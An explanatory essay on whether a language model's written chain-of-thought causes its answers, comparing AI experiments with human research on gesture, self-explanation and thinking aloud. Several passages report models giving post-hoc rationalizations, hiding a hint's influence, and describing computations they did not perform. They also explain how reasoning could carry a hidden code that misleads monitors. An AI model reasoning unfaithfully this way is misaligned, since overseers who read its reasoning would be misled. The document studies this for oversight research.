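# Does a language model's written reasoning drive its answer? What research on gesture, self-explanation and thinking aloud can teach

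## What would it mean for written reasoning to drive an answer?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Since the early 2020s, developers and users have had these models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain-of-thought*, before giving a final answer. This raises accuracy on many math and logic problems. A chain-of-thought looks like a record of thinking, and many safety researchers would like to read it to see why a model acts as it does. Jia and Mu (2026) point out in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* that this kind of monitoring only makes sense if the written steps constrain the answer. But the model could reach its answer some other way and still write plausible steps.

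Psychologists have had the same worry about people, who gesture, mutter and explain things to themselves while they work. *Externalized reasoning* covers all these outward expressions of thinking, as well as chain-of-thought. It *drives* an answer when it is one of the answer's causes, so that changing the reasoning would change the answer. It *accompanies* an answer when the two occur together but changing the reasoning would not change the answer.

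### How a model writes and re-reads its own text

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, often partly at random, and attaches it to the end. Then the network runs again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop in one line, which in plain symbols is:

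S(k+1) = S(k) + M(S(k))

S(0) is the user's question, M is the network, and the plus sign means "attach to the end". Suppose a model writes 400 tokens of reasoning and then answers. The run of the network that produces the first token of the answer takes the question and all 400 tokens as input. The chain-of-thought is therefore an output of the earlier runs and an input to the later ones.

During each run, the network turns every token into a long list of numbers and transforms that list through a stack of layers. These intermediate numbers are the model's *activations*. Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model that Jia and Mu studied, has 42 layers, each holding 3,584 numbers for every token. Because a run passes through the layers only once, it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces an output. A problem that needs more steps takes many runs.

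Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard and whose memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. Anyone in that position would write down partial results. They would also do some of the arithmetic in their head and write only the outcome, and they might use abbreviations that other people wouldn't understand.

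Real systems do store activations from earlier tokens in a cache between runs to save time. Levy and colleagues argue that a fresh run over the same tokens would reproduce everything in the cache. That seems right, but they also note that each extra token gives the network slightly more computing capacity, whatever the token is. So a chain-of-thought could in principle help just by being long, even if its wording contributed very little.

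### Four causal patterns

The loop guarantees that the text *can* affect the answer. It doesn't guarantee that it will, because the question is still sitting in the input and the network can answer from it directly. With arrows for "causes", the possibilities look like this:

- Text drives answer: question → text → answer
- Common cause: text ← question and internal state → answer
- Answer first: question → internal answer → text, and internal answer → written answer
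- Mixture: question → text → answer, alongside question → answer, in proportions that vary by task

Long multiplication is a natural example of text driving the answer. The model writes partial products, then adds the numbers on the page, so changing a digit in one of them changes the total. The text and the answer can instead have a common cause, the question. For example, a model that has memorized the capital of Australia can also write a paragraph about how Canberra was chosen, but it would still answer Canberra if someone edited that paragraph.

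In the answer-first pattern, the text is a *post-hoc rationalization*, reasoning composed to fit an answer the model had already reached. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked the company's model, Claude, for the cosine of a large number and gave it a hint about the answer. They traced the internal computation and found that it ran backwards from the hint to intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted answer. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) could predict this kind of rationalization from activations recorded before the model wrote any reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports frequent gaps, across nine models, between internal commitment to an answer and its appearance in the text.

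Editing the written reasoning cannot show whether the answer came first and shaped the reasoning or whether something else caused both, because the answer would stay the same in either case. To distinguish them, an experimenter would have to change the model's internal answer and see whether the reasoning changes to match.

Most of the evidence points to a mixture of patterns. In *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used two tests to find out which pattern a model follows on a given task. In one, they kept the question fixed and corrupted the reasoning, which for arithmetic meant swapping in random digits. In the other, they kept the reasoning fixed and added a misleading remark to the question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, ran similar tests on GPT-4.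 On multiplication, corrupted reasoning cut accuracy from 81.6% to 4.0%, and the misleading remark did no harm. On addition, corrupted reasoning hardly changed accuracy (99.8% to 99.4%), but the misleading remark cut it to 82.6%. GPT-4 seems to have based its answers on its written reasoning in multiplication but not in addition.

Fu and colleagues sort each task into a causal type by whether these drops are statistically significant. This test is crude, because it gives the same label, "causal chain", to a set of logic puzzles on which accuracy fell only from 70.8% to 62.6% and to the multiplication task, on which accuracy collapsed. It is better to treat how much the written reasoning drives the answer as a matter of degree.

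Jia and Mu measured it that way. They took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved, planted an error in one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The continuation followed the error to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on a general-knowledge exam and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Their explanation is that a model relies more on its written reasoning when a task is harder for that model. GPT-4's results on addition and multiplication are consistent with this. Both models are well behind the best of 2026, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. If Jia and Mu are right, a stronger model would rely on its written reasoning only on harder problems.

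### Driving is one thing, faithfulness another

*Faithfulness* is how accurately the stated reasoning reports what produced the answer. Reasoning can be faithful or unfaithful whether or not it drives the answer.

| | Reports the cause accurately | Misreports the cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Drives the answer** | A model writes the partial products of a long multiplication and adds those same numbers | A user's hint slants the written comparison of options, which never mentions the hint, and the slanted comparison leads to the hinted option |
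| **Accompanies the answer** | A model could find the square root of 0.64 without writing anything, and writes out the step it computed internally | A model adds 36 and 59 by one method and then describes another |

The addition example comes from Anthropic. Inside Claude, one pathway estimated the sum while another computed the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described carrying the 1, as taught in school. That explanation came after the answer, so it can't have caused the answer, and it also misdescribed how Claude had done the addition.

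The square root example is less certain to belong in its cell. Anthropic's researchers found internal activity that matched the written step, taking the root of 64, so the text was accurate. They did not report deleting the text to see whether the answer changed. The example belongs there only if the model could have reached the answer without writing the step, which is plausible for a calculation this easy.

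Written reasoning is most likely to mislead a reader when it drives the answer but misreports what caused it. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a way to detect this. The researchers found 40 problems on which a hint raised the chance of the hinted answer by at least ten percentage points. For each problem, they picked a chain-of-thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted its opening sentences under the same question with the hint removed, and sampled 100 answers from that point. If the answers still lean toward the hinted option, the sentences are carrying the hint's influence even though a reader would not find the hint in them.

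Levy and colleagues give a purer example, using a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence beginning 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 in which each entry depends on those before it. Such a program could add ten to every number it writes and subtract ten whenever it reads one back, so its working would run 11, 11, 12, 15, 24. The result would depend on every figure, but an outsider would misread them all. Although nobody has shown that models use a code like this in ordinary reasoning, the example establishes that a text's usefulness to the system that wrote it is no evidence that the text means what it appears to mean.

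The research literature often does not separate the two properties. *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024) uses "faithfulness" for how reliably a model uses its reasoning steps, which is closer to driving. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires four things: each step must make a difference to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the reasoning must disclose every critical cause, and it must follow correct standards of inference. On this definition the square-root cell is empty, because an accurate account that makes no difference to the conclusion fails the first requirement. The definition is reasonable for someone deciding whether to trust a medical system, but less useful for interpreting experiments, which usually measure one property at a time.

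In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) expected that reasoning which more often reports what influenced an answer would also affect the answer more. They studied difficult science questions on which a planted hint had changed a model's answer. Qwen3-8B's reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases, against 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B, yet hiding the reasoning from the answering step shifted Qwen's answers less. They concluded that this measure of dependence is biased. Another measure, based on how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in each token's representation, ranked the models as they expected. They may well be right about the bias, but a model's reasoning can also report more and affect the answer less without contradiction. They themselves say that a text can determine the answer on paper without causing it.

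### Direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) uses a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots to illustrate the standard way to divide an influence among its routes. The pill may cause clots by itself, but it also prevents pregnancy, which causes clots too. The *total effect* is the whole difference the pill makes. The *direct effect* is the difference it makes when pregnancy stays as it would have been without the pill. The *indirect effect* is the difference that comes from the change in pregnancy alone. Here the direct and indirect effects work in opposite directions, so both could be large even if the total effect is small.

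For a language model, the question corresponds to the pill and the reasoning text to pregnancy. Paul and colleagues paired questions such as "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" with altered versions, here one about Neptune, and swapped the reasoning between the two. The right answer is "no" for Vulcan, the god of fire, and "yes" for Neptune, a sea god like Poseidon. A(question, text) is the share of trials in which the model answers "no". The numbers below are invented.

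| Question shown | Reasoning supplied | Share answering "no" (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Vulcan | the model's own | 90% |
| Vulcan | none | 70% |
| Vulcan | transplanted from Neptune | 40% |
| Neptune | transplanted from Vulcan | 75% |
| Neptune | the model's own | 10% |

For the Vulcan question "no" is correct, so the top three figures are also accuracies. The effects of switching from Vulcan to Neptune, counted as drops in "no" answers, are:

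- Total effect = A(Vulcan, Vulcan text) − A(Neptune, Neptune text) = 90 − 10 = 80 points
- Direct effect = A(Vulcan, Vulcan text) − A(Neptune, Vulcan text) = 90 − 75 = 15 points
- Indirect effect = A(Vulcan, Vulcan text) − A(Vulcan, Neptune text) = 90 − 40 = 50 points

The indirect effect measures how much the written reasoning drives the answer. Here it is 50 points, so this imaginary model's answer depends heavily on its text. The direct effect measures influence on the answer that doesn't pass through the text.

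The two effects, 15 and 50 points, add up to 65, but the total effect is 80. Pearl showed that the parts add up to the total in linear systems, and a language model isn't linear. Here the question has a larger effect with the Neptune text (40 − 10 = 30 points) than with the Vulcan text (15 points). Using the 30-point effect gives the full total, 50 + 30 = 80. So a claim that some percentage of an answer "comes from" the reasoning means little unless we know which text the experimenter held fixed.

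Deleting the reasoning removes whatever help the text gave, along with the extra computation that came with its length. A transplant replaces it with similar text that supports a wrong answer, so the two tests measure different things. Deletion lowers this model's score by 20 points, and a researcher who ran only that test would think the text fairly unimportant.

Neither test is conclusive when the answer doesn't change. In some of Jia and Mu's continuations, the model corrected the planted error with remarks like "wait, the problem says 3, not 7". The answer stayed the same in those cases, though the network had clearly processed the altered text.

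### Probes and steering

Researchers examine or change a network's activations to find out what it holds internally. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations, such as which option a model is going to choose. *Steering* means changing the activations along a chosen direction to see how the output changes. Anthropic's researchers used steering while Claude was writing a rhyming couplet. Before the second line began, they found activity for the planned last word, "rabbit". When they subtracted it, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit".

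In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes information, meaning activity that correlates with some fact, from use, meaning whether that activity affects anything downstream. Probes rely on information, so it takes an intervention to show that the network uses what a probe detects. Jia and Mu's probes predicted well above chance whether Gemma would follow a planted error, correct it or ignore it. But pushing the activations along the probe's own direction, over 11,556 generated continuations, failed to turn one behavior into another. Pushing along eight directions together flipped about a quarter of the error-following cases at the strongest setting.

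### People who think out loud

Chalmers also compares chain-of-thought with a person thinking out loud. In both, the intermediate steps feed back into the reasoning once they are written or spoken. What people say while thinking out loud often (he adds "not always!") gives some insight into their reasoning. He is more doubtful about models, whose chains often give false reasons and probably leave out a good deal.

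People and models also differ in how they carry a thought forward. A person who stops talking still remembers the last thought, and can use a notepad to supplement memory. For a model, as Levy and colleagues stress, only the tokens pass from one run to the next. Silencing a person is therefore a different operation from deleting a model's text, even where the experiments look alike. Three bodies of research on people bear on this comparison.

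In think-aloud studies, people voice their thoughts during a task, and researchers use the record of what they say, the *think-aloud protocol*, as evidence of how they did it. A persistent concern with the method is *reactivity*, the possibility that reporting on one's thinking changes the thinking or its result.

In *self-explanation*, learners explain material to themselves while they study it or solve problems. Researchers study whether the explaining causes the learning, or whether people who would have learned more anyway also explain more.

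Gesture researchers study the hand movements people make as they talk and work things out. They want to know whether these movements change what a person thinks or only show it to others.

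## Does gesturing change thinking or only show it?

People in every known culture gesture when they talk. Goldin-Meadow (2024) notes in *The Mind Hidden in Our Hands* that people blind from birth do it too, although they have never seen anyone gesture. So the habit doesn't depend on copying others. Gesturing could still be a by-product of thinking, like a frown of concentration, and have no effect on the thinking itself.

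Most research concerns *representational gestures*, which depict an action, a shape or a path, or point to a place. A speaker who says "she throws a ball" while swinging an arm is making one. Psychologists can't tell whether gesturing affects thinking just by watching people, because the same thought could produce both the words and the gesture. They have therefore stopped people from gesturing, had them make meaningless movements instead, or told them which gesture to make. The results depend a good deal on whether they measured fluency, memory or problem solving.

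### Speaking with the hands held still

According to the *lexical retrieval hypothesis*, gestures help speakers find words. For example, "up" has a spatial meaning, so moving a hand upward should make the word easier to retrieve. If so, people who can't gesture should stumble more when they talk about space, but not when they talk about other things.

Rauscher, Krauss and Chen reported this pattern in 1996, and other researchers have widely cited their experiment as evidence that gesturing helps the person gesturing. Rauscher's team measured how fast people spoke and counted disfluencies, such as pauses, repeats and corrections. They also noted where each "um" fell, because an "um" inside a clause is more likely to reflect trouble finding a word than one between clauses.

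In *Do Gestures Really Facilitate Speech Production?*, Kısa, Goldin-Meadow and Casasanto (2021) expected to repeat the result and extend it to metaphors. They recruited 56 Stanford undergraduates in pairs. Each student studied a short written story for 60 seconds, then retold it to their partner. Some stories described real movement ("the rocket went higher"). Others used space as a metaphor ("my grades went higher"), and others made the same point without spatial words ("my grades got better"). Some pairs had to hold down a computer key with each hand while they spoke. The experimenters said the keys switched on the microphones, which gave the students a reason unrelated to gesture for keeping their hands down.

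Stopping the gestures made no detectable difference. Speakers with free hands produced 1,041 disfluencies in 4,000 phrases, and speakers holding keys produced 1,034 in 3,969. The two groups spoke at 211 and 213 words a minute. When speakers' hands were free, 47% of their "ums" and "uhs" fell inside clauses, compared with 42% when they held keys. The theory predicts the opposite, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kısa and colleagues ran 34 statistical tests. One passed the usual threshold before correction for the number of tests, and its result was also the opposite of what the theory predicts.

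A null result is only informative if the experiment could have found an effect. The speakers with free hands made 2,249 gestures, including 1,257 of the kinds that should help with spatial words if the theory is right. Kısa and colleagues also argue that thousands of phrases gave them ample statistical power. But each student spoke under only one of the two conditions, and more phrases from the same students can't fully make up for a small number of students. The experiment could have missed a small effect, but probably not a large one.

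They then went back to the 1996 paper and found that its evidence was weaker than its reputation suggested. The increase in disfluencies during spatial speech fell short of the usual .05 cut-off for significance (the paper gives p < .066). To show that preventing gestures disrupted spatial speech *more* than other speech, Rauscher and colleagues needed to compare the two directly, but they never reported that comparison for disfluencies. They did report one for speed, which was significant partly because people talked faster about nonspatial matters when they couldn't gesture, a result Rauscher and colleagues themselves found puzzling. For "ums" inside clauses, they reported a significant effect in spatial speech and no figures for nonspatial speech.

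In seven other experiments, published between 1975 and 2018, people folded their arms, sat on their hands or wore gloves stuck to a surface. None found a higher rate of disfluencies, but five had 26 participants or fewer, so they could have detected only a large increase. Two of the seven found slower speech. In one of these, the slowdown was the only significant result among 22 comparisons. In the other, participants wore electrodes on their forearms and had been warned that moving could ruin the recording, which might itself have slowed their speech.

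Kısa and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence that preventing gesture hurts speech production. That seems right for fluency, but it is too strong for finding difficult words. In three experiments, people had to produce the word that matched a definition or picture, and in two of them, people who couldn't gesture found fewer words. Kısa and colleagues discount these results because gesturing wasn't reliably associated with success. In one experiment, participants with free hands found 21% of the words when they gestured and 53% when they didn't. But the same participants gestured on 82% of the trials when a word was on the tip of their tongue, and on 16% or fewer of the others. If people gesture mainly when they are stuck, gesturing will be associated with failure even if it helps.

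The theory's explanation does fail in these experiments. In the one with children, success was associated with every kind of movement, including self-touch, not just with gestures that depicted something. Restraint may simply make children uncomfortable. We still don't know whether holding the hands still makes rare words harder to find, but there is little reason to think that gestures work by priming particular words.

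### Remembering letters while explaining mathematics

Gesture might instead reduce the mental effort of explaining something. Working memory, which keeps information in mind for a few seconds, has limited capacity. If explaining takes up less of it when people can move their hands, more is left for other tasks.

In *Explaining Math*, Goldin-Meadow, Nusbaum and colleagues (2001) tested this by giving people two tasks at once. Adults factored an expression such as x² + 4x + 4 and then saw some letters to remember. They explained how they had solved the problem, with their hands either free or still, and then recalled the letters. Children did a similar task with easier mathematics. Both groups remembered significantly more when they gestured. The letters were unrelated to the mathematics, so recall indicated how much capacity the explanation left over.

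*Individual Differences in Frequency and Saliency of Speech-Accompanying Gestures* describes a 2004 study in which Wagner, Nusbaum and Goldin-Meadow tested people's memory for letters and for a pattern of black squares in a grid. People who could gesture did better on both tasks. If gesturing only shifted the load from verbal memory to visual memory, it should have helped people remember the letters but made the pattern harder to remember.

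The simplest reading of Cook, Yip and Goldin-Meadow (2012), *Gestures, but not meaningless movements, lighten working memory load when explaining math*, is that gesturing helps because the movement is related to the explanation. People recalled more letters when they gestured than when they made meaningless hand movements or kept their hands still. One could object that the other two conditions made recall harder, since moving the hands arbitrarily while talking takes effort, and so does remembering to keep them still. Researchers have run a similar test on language models by replacing the reasoning with filler tokens, which add length but no content.

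The benefit doesn't extend to every kind of explanation. Overoye and Wilson (2020), in *Does Gesture Lighten the Load?*, kept the two-task design but replaced the mathematics with verbal analogies, such as "hat is to head as roof is to ...". Students solved an analogy, saw six digits for five seconds, explained their answer and wrote down the digits. They did this for 20 analogies while gesturing and 20 with their hands flat on the table. The 40 students in the analysis recalled 42% of the digits with their hands still and 39% when gesturing. In a second experiment, which used consonants instead of digits, 21 students recalled 38% with their hands still and 33% when gesturing.

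These differences are small, about a fifth to a third of an item on a list of six, and both were barely significant (p = .04 for each). But both went in the opposite direction from the earlier work. Overoye and Wilson told their students to gesture, whereas the 2001 experiment only allowed it, and following the instruction could take effort. That can't be the whole explanation, because Cook and colleagues also asked people to gesture and still found a benefit.

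Overoye and Wilson suggest that the difference comes from the task. Factoring follows the same steps every time, so pointing at the numbers can give people a structure to reuse in each explanation. Each analogy is new, so someone explaining that a belt goes around a waist as the equator goes around the globe may have to build a vivid mental picture to gesture about it, and holding that picture in mind takes up memory. This is plausible, but they had no video, so they couldn't check which gestures people made. When they separated analogies about space and shape from the rest, gesturing didn't help with either kind.

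### Changing how people solve a problem

The experiments so far largely fixed what people said. Kısa and colleagues' students had to retell a story as accurately as they could, which left little room for gesture to change their ideas. Kita, Alibali and Chu (2017), in *How Do Gestures Influence Thinking and Speaking?*, argue that gesture matters most in changing ideas. Their *gesture-for-conceptualization hypothesis* is that gestures bring information about space and movement into a person's thinking and help the person hold, rearrange and select it. If so, stopping people from gesturing should change what they say and which strategy they choose, even if they talk just as smoothly.

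In one experiment, adults saw a row of interlocking gears and had to predict which way a particular one would turn. Those who could gesture often imagined each gear turning in sequence. Those who couldn't were more likely to use the rule that if the number of gears is odd, the last one turns the same way as the first. The rule is more abstract and surely quicker for a long row. So gesture can affect a person's reasoning without improving it.

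Similar effects appear in other tasks:

- In conservation problems, which test whether a child understands that a quantity stays the same when its shape changes, children who could gesture tended to mention heights, widths and shapes. Children who couldn't often pointed out that the quantities had been equal to begin with.
- Fifth graders discussing moral dilemmas expressed more than one person's point of view most often when an experimenter had encouraged them to gesture, less often when they were merely free to, and least often when they had to keep their hands still.
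- People who rehearsed a route by tracing it silently in the air remembered it better than people who pictured it while holding a softball in each hand.

If people were randomly assigned to have their hands free or restrained, these experiments are good evidence of causation, though any experiment of this kind also makes people do something unnatural. Two of the three researchers who proposed the hypothesis also worked on the gear and conservation experiments, so more tests by other researchers would help. Some of the support is also weak. Kita and colleagues cite a 1984 study in which people used more vivid imagery when they could gesture. Kısa and colleagues found that this was one of six measures in the study and that the result (p = .02) would not remain significant after correction for testing all six.

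In *Gesture Changes Thought by Grounding It in Action* (2010), Beilock and Goldin-Meadow tested whether a particular gesture affects later behavior. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The largest disk was so heavy that people needed both hands to lift it, but the smallest was light enough to lift with one. After solving the puzzle, adults explained how they had done it. All of them gestured, sometimes using one hand to show the smallest disk moving and sometimes using two.

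Then they solved the puzzle again. For half of them, the experimenters had secretly swapped in a set whose smallest disk needed two hands to lift. In this group, the more one-handed gestures a person had made, the more moves and time the second attempt took. The group with unchanged disks showed no such relationship. When Beilock and Goldin-Meadow left out the explanation, so that nobody gestured between attempts, the swap did not affect performance.

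The result fits a theory called *gesture as simulated action*, which holds that when people think or talk about an action, their brains partly rehearse it, and a strong enough rehearsal comes out as a gesture. This would explain why people's gestures conveyed the disk's weight, even though nobody needs to mention weight to explain the puzzle. But the theory is about where gestures come from, and it leaves open whether they have any effect once made.

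The experiment doesn't quite establish that gesturing changed people's thinking, because people chose their own gestures. Remembering the disk as very light might have led someone both to gesture with one hand and to do badly after the swap. The version without explanations counts against this, since the memory should have hurt performance there too. But that version removed the talking as well as the gestures, so the experiment gives good evidence that explaining the puzzle changed how people later solved it, and weaker evidence that the gestures were responsible.

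People also gesture over this puzzle without talking. In *Co-thought gesturing supports more complex problem solving*, people first worked out the moves in their heads. Of the 38 who were free to gesture, 11 gestured for a three-disk puzzle and 18 for a four-disk one. On the four-disk puzzle, gesturing helped people with lower visual working memory. They weren't explaining the moves to anyone, so communication can't account for the benefit.

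### Teaching children which gesture to make

Goldin-Meadow writes that manipulating gestures is more convincing than observing spontaneous ones. She, Cook and Mitchell did this in *Gesturing Gives Children New Ideas About Math* (2009), where they taught children to solve problems such as 3 + 5 + 7 = __ + 7. A common mistake is to add all the numbers on the left and write 15. The correct answer is 8, and a quick way to get it is to notice the 7 on both sides and add only the 3 and the 5.

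The 128 fourth-graders had all failed a test on such problems, according to Medical Xpress (2009), and the researchers divided them into groups at random. Every child learned to say that the two sides of the problem had to be equal. What the children did with their hands differed:

| Group | Words | Hands |
|---|---|---|
| Correct gesture | "Make the sides equal" strategy | A V-shaped hand under the 3 and the 5, then a point at the blank |
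| Partly correct gesture | Same | Points at the 5 and the 7 on the left, then at the blank |
| No gesture | Same | None |

The partly correct gesture conveys that two numbers go together but indicates the wrong two. Children who made the correct gesture learned the most, followed by those who made the partly correct one, then those who made none. Moving the hands was therefore not all that mattered, because both gesture groups did that. The teachers never said or gestured that two numbers should be grouped, so the children must have picked up the idea from their own hands or worked it out for themselves. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group contained more children who would have worked it out.

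This is about as direct a test as there can be of whether gesture drives thinking. When the experimenters kept the words the same but changed the content of the gesture, the children's performance changed. They had in effect created a gesture-speech mismatch, in which the hands convey different information from the words. It is less clear why the partly correct gesture helped at all. The children may have benefited from getting part of the right idea, or pointing at the problem may have made them look at it more carefully.

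Goldin-Meadow, Cook and Mitchell also asked how the gesture had its effect. After the lesson, many children in the correct-gesture group said that they had grouped two numbers, although nobody had told them to say so. In the statistical analysis, these new explanations *mediated* the gesture's effect on test scores, meaning that the benefit seemed to pass through them. Pearl calls this an indirect effect. But the experimenters assigned the gestures but not the explanations. A child who understood grouping would both mention it and solve more problems, even if putting it into words did not help. The mediation result is therefore weaker evidence than the difference between the groups.

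Gesture also seems to make learning last. In *Gesturing makes learning last*, Cook, Mitchell and Goldin-Meadow (2008) had children learn to solve the same type of problem while speaking, gesturing or doing both. Live Science's *Simple Gesturing Helps Students Learn* reports that, of the 84 children, those who had gestured and spoken retained 92% of what they had learned four weeks later, compared with 80% for those who had only gestured and 33% for those who had only spoken. Gesturing made a much larger difference than speaking.

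In *From Action to Abstraction* (2014), Novack and colleagues tested whether children learn from gesture because it represents something or just because it involves them physically. They taught third-graders a strategy by having some move objects, some mime moving them, and some make a more abstract gesture. All three groups learned to solve the kind of problem they had practiced, but only the children who gestured could generalize the idea to other problems. *Effects of gesture and action training on the retention of math equivalence* also reports that children learned from both actions and gestures. Physical involvement may therefore be enough to learn a procedure, but applying it to new problems seems to require a movement that represents something.

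Goldin-Meadow writes, "We do not really know why gesture changes our minds." Gesture may give learners a pictorial, continuous format alongside the fixed categories of language. It may also bring the brain's systems for action into learning, but that can't fully explain the effect, because moving real objects uses those systems too and did not help children to generalize.

### Which effects are causal?

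The evidence supports different verdicts for different effects:

| Possible effect of gesturing | Is it causal? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Children learn and retain mathematical equivalence | Yes | Experimenters assigned the gestures, and their content made a difference |
| People remember more while explaining mathematics | Yes, probably because the gestures are meaningful | Meaningless movements gave no such benefit |
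| People remember more while explaining verbal analogies | Not supported | Recall was slightly worse with gesture in two small experiments |
| People choose different strategies or ideas | Probably, especially in spatial problems | Preventing gesture changed what people said in several tasks |
| One-handed gestures impair later puzzle solving | Suggestive | People chose their own gestures |
| People speak more fluently | Not supported | A large dataset and earlier experiments found no reliable effect |
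| People find rare words more easily | Unclear | Results conflict, and gestures that depict something had no special role |

The strongest of these results concern learning. Children who gesture during a lesson do better on a later test, which means that gesturing changed what they knew. This doesn't show that a gesture made while solving a problem determines the answer to that problem. The gear experiment comes closer to testing this, because people gestured and chose a strategy during the same task. But preventing gesture changed how people worked toward an answer, not necessarily the answer itself, since different methods can lead to the same answer.

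## What does it show when hands and words disagree?

A gesture can be informative even if it has no effect on an answer, because people sometimes express an idea with their hands that they leave out of their words. Goldin-Meadow gives the example of a nine-year-old solving 3 + 5 + 7 = __ + 7. The girl writes 15 in the blank and says she added the numbers on the left. As she explains this, she puts one hand under the 7 on the left and the other under the 7 on the right.

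Someone who only heard her would conclude that she had ignored the right side of the equation. Her gestures suggest that she had noticed the same number on both sides, which is key to the quick way of finding the correct answer, 8. Researchers have used gesture-speech mismatches like this one to find out whether children know things they don't say.

The girl's explanation fits her answer, since the numbers on the left do add up to 15, and it may be a faithful account of how she reached it. But it leaves out an idea that she seems to have had but not used.

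### Coding speech and gesture separately

A coder who hears "I added the numbers" may see adding in whatever the hands do next. Garber, Alibali and Goldin-Meadow (1998), in *Knowledge Conveyed in Gesture Is Not Tied to the Hands*, avoided this by having one coder listen to each videotaped explanation with the picture off and another watch it with the sound off. Both coders worked from a list of six procedures that children commonly use. For the girl's problem, the list would look like this:

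| Procedure | Answer | Typical words | Typical gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add all the numbers | 22 | "I added 3 plus 5 plus 7 plus 7" | Points at all four numbers, then the blank |
| Add up to the equals sign | 15 | "I added 3 plus 5 plus 7" | Points at the three numbers on the left, then the blank |
| Carry a number across | 3 | "There's no other 3, so I put it there" | Points at the 3, then the blank |
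| Make the sides equal | 8 | "The left is 15, so the 7 needs 8 more" | Sweeps a hand across the left side, then the right |
| Group two numbers | 8 | "I just added 3 and 5" | Makes a grabbing shape below the 3 and the 5, then points at the blank |
| Add and subtract | 8 | "I added up the left and took away 7" | Points at the three numbers on the left, then pulls a hand down under the 7 on the right |

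The girl's words belong in the second row. Her explanation counts as a mismatch because marking the two 7s conveys something different from adding up the left side, even though it doesn't complete any of the six procedures.

A second coder repeated part of the work and agreed with the first on 98% of the spoken explanations and 86% of the gestured ones. Gestures are therefore somewhat harder to classify than words, but coders still classify them fairly consistently.

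### Which children learn from a lesson?

In 1986, Church and Goldin-Meadow tested children aged five to eight on conservation problems. In one problem, an experimenter spreads out one of two equal rows of checkers and asks whether the rows still have the same number. *Gesture's Role in Speaking, Learning, and Creating Language* (Goldin-Meadow and Alibali, 2013) describes a boy who said the number had changed "because you moved them". As he spoke, he pointed back and forth between the rows, pairing each checker with one in the other row, which is a way to see that the rows are still equal.

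Children who produced many mismatches before a lesson on conservation were more likely to benefit from it. Goldin-Meadow, Alibali and Church (1993) report in *Transitions in Concept Acquisition* that most of the children who first gave a correct explanation in words after the lesson had already expressed it in gesture.

Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow found a similar pattern in 1988 with problems like the girl's. They tested 37 children aged nine and ten, none of whom solved any of the six problems correctly. They classed children as mismatchers if at least three of their six explanations contained a mismatch, and as matchers otherwise. All the children then had a lesson on the principle that the two sides of an equation are equal. *Is Gesture-Speech Mismatch A General Index of Transitional Knowledge?* (Perry, Church and Goldin-Meadow, 1992) reports that 62% of the mismatchers later solved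 both the original type of problem and a new type involving multiplication, compared with 25% of the matchers.

In 1977 the psychologist Charles Brainerd pointed out that many studies of "readiness to learn" had compared children who already knew part of a concept with children who knew none of it. The first group scored higher after a lesson but hadn't improved more. Differences in starting scores can't explain the 1988 result, because all the children in that study started from zero. Age, school grade and mathematical ability don't account for it either, since mismatching improved a statistical model's predictions even when the model included all three.

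Alibali and Goldin-Meadow (1993) tracked how 63 fourth-graders' explanations changed from problem to problem, before and during instruction. On the first test, 35 of the children were mismatchers, 23 were matchers, and five never gestured. Most of the children who gestured went through all or part of the same sequence: first one wrong procedure in both words and gestures, then one procedure in words and a different one in gestures, and finally one correct procedure in both.

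Mismatching doesn't always lead to a correct answer, though. In 1990, Church followed children for several months without teaching them conservation, and many went from mismatching back to a single wrong idea. So a mismatch seems to mean that a child's understanding is unstable, and a lesson can influence which way it settles.

Adults show something similar. Ping, Church and colleagues (2021), in *Unpacking the Gestures of Chemistry Learners*, studied college students learning about stereoisomers, which are molecules with the same atoms and bonds but a different arrangement in space. A student might rotate a hand while explaining an answer without mentioning rotation. Students who conveyed relevant information only in gesture before a short lesson were more likely to do well after it. Conveying it in speech, with or without a gesture, didn't predict success. This is a little surprising, because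 a student who can state a relevant idea before the lesson should have an advantage. It suggests that mismatches don't just identify the students who know more.

### Was the idea really missing from their words?

A child who gestures an idea on one problem might say it aloud on the next. Goldin-Meadow and colleagues checked for this by reviewing the six explanations that each of the 58 gesturing children gave before instruction. Across all six, a child expressed an average of 1.28 procedures only in gesture, 0.28 only in speech and 1.31 in both. Mismatchers averaged 1.77 gesture-only procedures, compared with 0.52 for matchers.

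The difference is larger for correct ideas. Thirty-four of the 58 children expressed at least one correct procedure in their explanations. Of these, 26 did so only in gesture, eight did so in both gesture and words, and none did so only in words. A researcher reading only transcripts of the children's speech would have missed the correct ideas of 26 children.

Goldin-Meadow and colleagues also asked how two different ideas come out at the same moment. They compared two models:

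- In the first, the child picks one idea. If the child can put it into both words and gestures, the two match. If it can come out only in gesture, the child picks another idea to talk about, which produces a mismatch.
- In the second, the child picks an idea to gesture and, independently, an idea to say. They match only by coincidence.

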